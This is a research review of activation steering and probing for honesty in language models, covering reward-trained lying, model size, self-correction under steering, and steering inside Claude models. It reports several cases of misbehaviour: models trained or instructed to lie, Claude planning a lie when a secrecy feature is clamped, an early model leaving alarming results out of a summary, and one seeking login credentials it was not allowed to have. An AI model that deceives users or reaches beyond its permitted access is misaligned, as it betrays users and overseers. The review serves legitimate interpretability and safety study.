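At the last layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the truth, and the first probe's low AUC doesn't show that training had erased or hidden it. However, the prompt had stated the secret, so the second probe may have been detecting a retained copy of it.

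Whether a direction represents the truth or the model's answer matters for steering, because a model might lie by working out the truth and then reversing it. Steering the model towards "the secret is 1" before the reversal should make it tell a rival that the secret is 0. Steering it towards the answer 1 after the reversal should make it say 1, whatever the secret is. The same intervention could therefore strengthen a lie at one layer and weaken it at another.

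### Small and large doses

Jayabahu steered with both directions at the last token of the prompt, using a version of Gemma-2-9B that was instructed to lie to rivals but had no reward training. The mixed direction, from the probe trained on allies and rivals, was much better at detecting the truth. But pushing activations along it at layer 32 of 42, by up to about 9% of their length, did not steadily raise or lower the share of truthful answers to rivals, which stayed between 21% and 23% as the push grew eightfold.

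Much stronger steering did have some effect. Jayabahu raised the push to 1.37 times the activation's length, steering both ways along each direction, and looked at trials where the secret was 1. Without steering, 42% of answers were truthful. The mixed direction moved that share between 37% and 52%. The ally direction, from the probe trained on allies alone, moved it between 16% and 93%, although it was worse at detecting the truth.

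The effect also depended on the layer. The table gives the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Layer | Cosine | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.996 | Similar for both directions |
| 16 | 0.986 | Similar for both directions |
| 24 | 0.773 | Ally direction stronger at moderate doses; both fully control the answer at high doses |
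| 32 | 0.603 | Ally direction much stronger |
| 40 | 0.540 | Almost none for either direction |

At layer 24, a push of at least 0.92 times the activation's length fully controlled the model's answer but did not make it honest. The model always answered 1 or always answered 0, depending on the sign of the push, so it was truthful only when the secret happened to match. At layer 40, steering had almost no effect, even though the mixed probe could detect the truth perfectly there. With only two layers left, the push may have come too late to change the answer, but Jayabahu did not establish the cause.

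Models that had learned to lie through rewards were harder to make truthful. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even with a push 1.35 times the activation's length. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B model, it had no effect with a push about 1.1 times the activation's length, but at 2.2 times it made 57% of answers truthful when the secret was 1. The ally direction achieved 100% with the smaller push.

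Pushes this large would probably ruin ordinary text, since a far smaller push ruined it in Wu and colleagues' tests. Jayabahu's measure can't detect such damage because it only compares the probabilities of two allowed letters. A single letter also can't show whether the model would change its answer later in a conversation.

Ablation didn't settle whether the reward-trained model used the truth. Removing the mixed direction left its behaviour unchanged, but a new probe could still recover the secret with an AUC of 1.000. Removing up to eight directions lowered the AUC to about 0.6 at layer 32, still slightly above what probes achieved with shuffled labels, but it stayed above 0.9 at layer 24. Because some of the information always remained, the model could still have been using it.

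Steering may fail even when it is applied at the right location. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) used an artificial task unrelated to truth and steered at a site already shown to affect the output. The effect grew steadily with steering strength but remained too small to bring out the suppressed behaviour.

### Removing a false premise from Minerva-7B

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. For each of 25 facts, they wrote five prompts containing the same falsehood. One prompt asked for the population of "London, capital of France". The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly, and 18 of those errors came from prompts that assumed the falsehood while asking about something else.

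Davide and Collovà found that in 25 of the 29 errors, the true name was still among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the late layers. They used a Jacobian lens, which converts an activation into a score for every token while accounting for the effect of later layers.

The researchers first ablated the direction for the false name in layers 19 to 29. Annotators who didn't know which intervention had produced each answer judged that this restored the truth in 11 of the 25 cases and made the answer worse in 3. Ablating a random direction didn't restore the truth in any case. The researchers then ablated the direction of a probe trained to distinguish false premises from true ones, which also didn't restore the truth in any case and changed only 3 outputs at all. They conclude that the probe had found a real representation that doesn't control the answer.

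That conclusion is too strong, partly because the ablation was applied in layers 19 to 29. The probe classified only about 61% of premises correctly in those layers, compared with 77% at layer 10, where it was most accurate. The model might have finished using the information before layer 19.

The ablation was also an odd way to test whether the model uses this information. The probe's direction marks a premise as false, so removing it should, if anything, make the model less likely to correct the falsehood. It would be more informative to ablate the direction on prompts where the model already corrects the falsehood, or to shift activations along it on prompts where the model doesn't.

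Ablating the false name works differently because it blocks a particular word. When Davide and Collovà ablated the true name on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 answers. In one, the model attributed the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter". Ablating a name controls the output strongly, but the researcher has to know in advance which word is false, so it can't replace a general truth direction.

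### Which explanations could depend on model size?

The experiments leave five main explanations for a direction that reveals the truth without changing the answer. They call for different checks.

| Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The direction tracks something correlated with truth | Apply the same probe to cases where the two differ, such as lies |
| The output doesn't use this copy of the truth | Steer along other directions that carry truth at the same place |
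| The push is at the wrong layer or token | Repeat it at several layers and tokens |
| The push is too small | Increase it until the output starts to degrade |
| The answer has no room to change | Measure log probabilities, and choose questions with intermediate scores |

The first explanation may apply more to smaller models. In Marks and Tegmark's plots of number comparisons, true and false statements separated along a common direction only in the 70B model. If searches in smaller models more often find a direction for some feature narrower than truth, steering will seem to improve with size, even if a better search would find a good direction in the smaller models too.

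Larger models may have more unused copies, since Boxo and colleagues found far more deception directions in Qwen 14B than in Qwen 3B. Extra copies should weaken ablation more than steering, because steering can still work along any direction that the later layers use.

Larger models also have more layers, so a search that tries only two or three layers is more likely to miss the useful ones. In Jayabahu's Gemma model, the ally direction had a strong effect at layer 32 and almost none at layer 40. The strength of the push is mainly a measurement problem rather than a problem of model size.

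A larger model can have much more or much less room to improve than a smaller one. When Long and colleagues told models to judge simple statements incorrectly, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the correct answer 10% of the time and the 70B version 60%. An intervention that restored honesty could therefore gain up to 90 percentage points in the smaller model but only 40 in the larger. In Gemma-2, the larger model had more room to improve, because the 2B version answered correctly 49% of the time and the 9B version only 16%.

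## Do larger models resist or reinterpret the intervention?

Steering that changes a model's next word may not change the rest of its answer, and its effect may differ later in a conversation. In one experiment, the largest of five models recovered from steering partway through an answer in rare cases, though its size may not have been the reason. In another, the same intervention had opposite effects before and after a role-play conversation. Anthropic has also steered honesty-related features in its own models, but those experiments don't show how the effect depends on size.

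### Does the effect last through a long answer?

Steering at a single token can affect the rest of an answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering OLMo 3 7B towards refusal at only the last token of the prompt made it begin with "Sorry" and then complete the refusal without further steering. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so an opening like this makes a refusal likely even after steering stops. An honest first sentence might similarly make the rest of an answer more likely to be honest, but this experiment tested only refusal.

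Within a single token, the effect seems to depend on the vector persisting from layer to layer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested this by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. In all 14 cases, seven in a Llama model and seven in a Qwen model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. A vector that has to persist this long could weaken along the way, which fits Ali and colleagues' suspicion that later layers in larger models overwhelm it. But a test of two models can't show whether model size matters.

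A different problem with steering at every token is that the pushes can build up. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested this with Qwen3-8B over 20 turns of conversation. With a difference-in-means vector for a chosen concept, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck in repetition. With the paper's own method, the share fell only from 93% to 80%. The researchers had tuned every method on the first turn, so the drops show that settings chosen for one reply can work poorly over a longer conversation.

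Steering less often may avoid the build-up. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models only at paragraph breaks, about 36 per answer, or 3–5% of the tokens. It found no fading of the effect between the start and end of answers to 120 mathematics questions.

### Recovery while the push continues

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) examined whether models correct themselves while being steered. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models (2B, 9B and 27B). Each model answered everyday requests, such as how to organize a closet, while the researchers steered it towards an unrelated topic at every generated token.

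The steering used sparse autoencoder features, and the strength was set separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that a judge model scored at 30 out of 100 on average. This was meant to disrupt each model's answers about equally. The judge also marked every point where the steered model openly started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right". A recovery counted only if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

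Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and about half of these restarts led to an improvement, so it recovered in 3.8% of all answers. Each of the other models recovered in less than 1%. In one answer, the 70B model was supposed to explain probability while the intervention pushed it toward body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability fairly well. The second attempt scored 75 instead of 100 because it also mentioned a law of optics.

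Several checks make it unlikely that the result is an artifact. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers. Llama-3.3-70B also had by far the most recoveries when four other models judged the answers. When McKenzie and colleagues replaced the autoencoder features with vectors computed from random Wikipedia articles, the 70B model recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers, almost the same rate as before.

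Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker interventions left little to correct, and stronger ones made the model repeat itself.

### What triggers a restart?

A model might restart its answer because it detects the steering internally, or because it reads the off-topic text it has already written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave the 70B model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for steered answers to the same prompts. About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. So off-topic text alone is enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

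The text doesn't obviously explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text, which a judge scored for relevance:

- With no earlier text to build on, the model scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage written without steering, it scored 30.4.
- The text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5.

They conclude that having on-topic text to continue from explains only about half of the improvement. However, the third score comes from answers they selected because the model had recovered, while the other two come from fresh attempts in which the model may or may not recover. This selection probably accounts for some of the remaining difference.

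They also found 26 features that might be involved in the recovery by comparing the model's activations on answers paired with their own prompts and on answers shuffled between prompts. Removing these features cut the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly did not reduce recoveries.

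The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but they don't simply detect off-topic text. About half were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, and some were less active. Most restarts still happened after the features were removed. On 20 new prompts, removing all 26 lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a drop of only 12 recoveries to 9, with about 240 answers in each condition.

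### Is size the reason?

McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the models at different relative depths, 41% of the way through the layers in the 70B model and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the earlier layer for the 70B model because recoveries were clearer there, and they suggest that steering earlier leaves more computation in which to correct for it. The 8B model might have recovered more often if they had steered it earlier too.

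The Gemma models are a cleaner comparison, and their recovery rate doesn't grow much with size. The 27B model has roughly ten times as many parameters as the 2B model, but both recovered in under 1% of answers. This was true even though the researchers tried two layers in the 27B model and kept the one with more recoveries.

Size seems to matter more when the prompt asks for self-correction. When McKenzie and colleagues told models to stop and get back on track if they drifted off topic, restarts and recoveries increased more in larger models. In the 70B model, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Larger models may monitor their output better, or they may only follow such instructions better. Training Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

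Open restarts can't explain the shrinking effect that Ali and colleagues measured in Llama 2, because their models chose between two given answers and had no text of their own to correct. Even in the 70B model that McKenzie and colleagues tested, about 96% of steered answers showed no recovery of this kind. That count misses answers that drift back to the question without an open restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge for such cases, but it gave high scores to many answers in which a human saw little recovery.

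### Would a push towards truth or falsehood trigger restarts?

McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant topics, and list honesty steering as an open question. A truth or honesty direction might cause fewer restarts, for two reasons. First, a false answer can still be relevant, as "Sydney" is to a question about Australia's capital, whereas an answer about body positions is irrelevant to a question about probability. Second, the researchers left out the more abstract half of the labelled features because models rarely treated steering towards abstract features as abnormal. Honesty is closer to one of their abstract examples, turning down a request diplomatically, than to body positions.

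A model that can normally name Australia's capital might still correct itself after a shift towards falsehood makes it answer "Sydney". But the shift would remain active as the model processed that answer. Since shifting a truth direction can change whether a model labels a statement true or false, the same shift might also prevent the correction.

Steering a model towards truth should usually give it nothing to correct. The exception is a model instructed to lie, because an honest answer then departs from the prompt and "correcting" it would bring back the lie. If this were common, honesty steering should work poorly in Llama-3.3-70B, the model that restarts most. But *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering made Llama-3.3-70B much more honest on MASK.

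Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) provide more direct evidence on false answers in *Steering Awareness*. They trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector for a concept, such as "London", and to name the concept. They then tested five of the models on 150 factual questions, with a vector that pushed towards a particular wrong answer. The last two columns show how often the model gave that answer, averaged over six strengths.

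| Model | Pushes detected after training | Targeted wrong answer, before training | Targeted wrong answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 94.8% | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.9% | – | – |

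Before the training, no model reported more than about 8% of the pushes. Afterwards, the larger model reported more of them in both families with two sizes, and twice as many in Llama 3. But all five models tested on the factual questions gave the targeted wrong answer more often after the training than before. A model can therefore learn to report steering without getting better at resisting it.

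Part of this increase occurred because strong pushes made the original models produce garbled text, which didn't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5 32B's responses were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent under the same push and stated the wrong answer clearly.

Only the two original Qwen models can be compared to see how size affects a push towards false answers. The 32B model gave the targeted answer 3 percentage points less often than the 7B model, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers also used the same coefficients for both models without scaling them to the length of the activations. This comparison therefore gives no good reason to think that the larger model resists more.

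### Opposite effects before and after a conversation

Even if a model doesn't resist, the same push can have a different effect once the context has changed. In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic facts, reading the activation at the answer. For each question q, they compared the probe's score φ for the correct answer a⁺ with its score for the wrong answer a⁻, and added up the differences:

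margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A negative margin means that the probe mostly rates the wrong answers as more factual.

An "opposite day" instruction followed by a few reversed answers made the probe's margin negative. The probe may have tracked which answer the situation called for rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to its training data, so that it had to identify the factually correct answer in both ordinary and opposite-day settings.

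They then replayed two conversations written in advance, as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the assistant discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it taught the user about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The improved probe still worked on basic facts after both conversations, but its margin became negative on questions about each conversation's topic. After the chakras conversation, the model's own accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

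The model seems to be adapting to a role rather than learning new facts. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories presented openly as fiction had much less effect.

For the steering test, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe at the token before the answer, where steering could still change the answer. The probe predicted whether the model would say "Yes" or "No". In an empty context, steering along the probe's direction made "Yes" more likely, roughly as expected. The same steering made "No" more likely on questions about chakras after the chakras conversation, but it still had about the expected effect on questions about consciousness after the consciousness conversation.

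These results show that an intervention tested in a short prompt, or even in one long conversation, may not have the same effect in another conversation. They don't show that a push towards truth turns into a push towards falsehood, because the direction favoured "Yes" on every question, and "Yes" was correct for only half of them. Lampinen and colleagues also note that this direction was different from the one that had reversed in their reading tests.

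Model sizes were compared only by reading their representations, not by intervening on them. Over the conversations, the representations changed most in the 27B model and somewhat less in the 12B model, with little reliable change in the 4B model. It is unclear whether this is due to size itself or to the 4B model's weaker ability to follow a long context.

This finding complicates Glover's result that honesty steering in short scenarios worked better at each larger size of the same three Gemma models. If a large model rearranges its representations more as a conversation develops, a fixed direction could work better in it than in smaller models at first, but become less reliable later. Recomputing the direction from the current conversation, much as Zou and colleagues recomputed theirs for each question, might help. A test would need to steer all three sizes before and after the same conversations.

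### Steering inside Claude models

Anthropic's early experiments on honesty features, published in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), are demonstrations with single examples. The paper used a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and clamped features, holding each at a chosen value whatever the input.

In the main honesty example, a user asked the model to forget a word, and the model claimed that it had. The claim was false because transformers can't delete part of their context on request. When the researchers clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its highest observed value, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Clamping a secrecy feature to five times its highest value made the model plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

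The paper doesn't report success rates for these interventions or test any other model size. In several other case studies, the researchers computed difference vectors from the few examples they had used to find a feature. Most of these vectors failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where clamping the feature had worked.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a September 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, was the company's first to include interpretability tools in its safety evaluation. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card describes a test in which an early version of the model left alarming search results out of its summary while a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was active. The researchers monitored this feature but did not steer it, so the test doesn't show whether it contributed to the omission.

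They instead steered the model's representation of being tested, suppressing it by adding vectors a quarter as long as the average activation at the middle layer. In a test of whether the model goes along with instructions to mislead a user, several of these vectors made the model less likely to disclose the instructions. Some made it more likely, and steering with random features sometimes changed the scores by similar amounts.

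The card also contains the closest thing to a comparison between two Claude models. Suppressing this representation increased misaligned behaviour moderately in Sonnet 4.5 but only slightly in Opus 4.5. Anthropic infers that awareness of being tested has less influence on Opus 4.5. But the company had changed the training data partly to reduce that influence, and the vectors and tests also differed, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

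The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a clearer example of an intervention having an unexpected effect. Anthropic took a session in which an early version of the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't meant to have. Amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made the search less likely, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also made the search less likely, but because the model pursued the task in ordinary ways instead.

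In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification caused refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an act and disapproval of it. If a deception feature works the same way, moderate amplification might make a model lie, while stronger amplification might make it object to lying. That would be another reason to test a range of strengths in every model.

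The Mythos Preview researchers also suppressed representations of being tested, this time at every layer and with a strength of 0.1. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The card's section on model internals doesn't compare model sizes or report steering along an honesty direction. Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, would be a good candidate for that experiment because Anthropic reports that it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.
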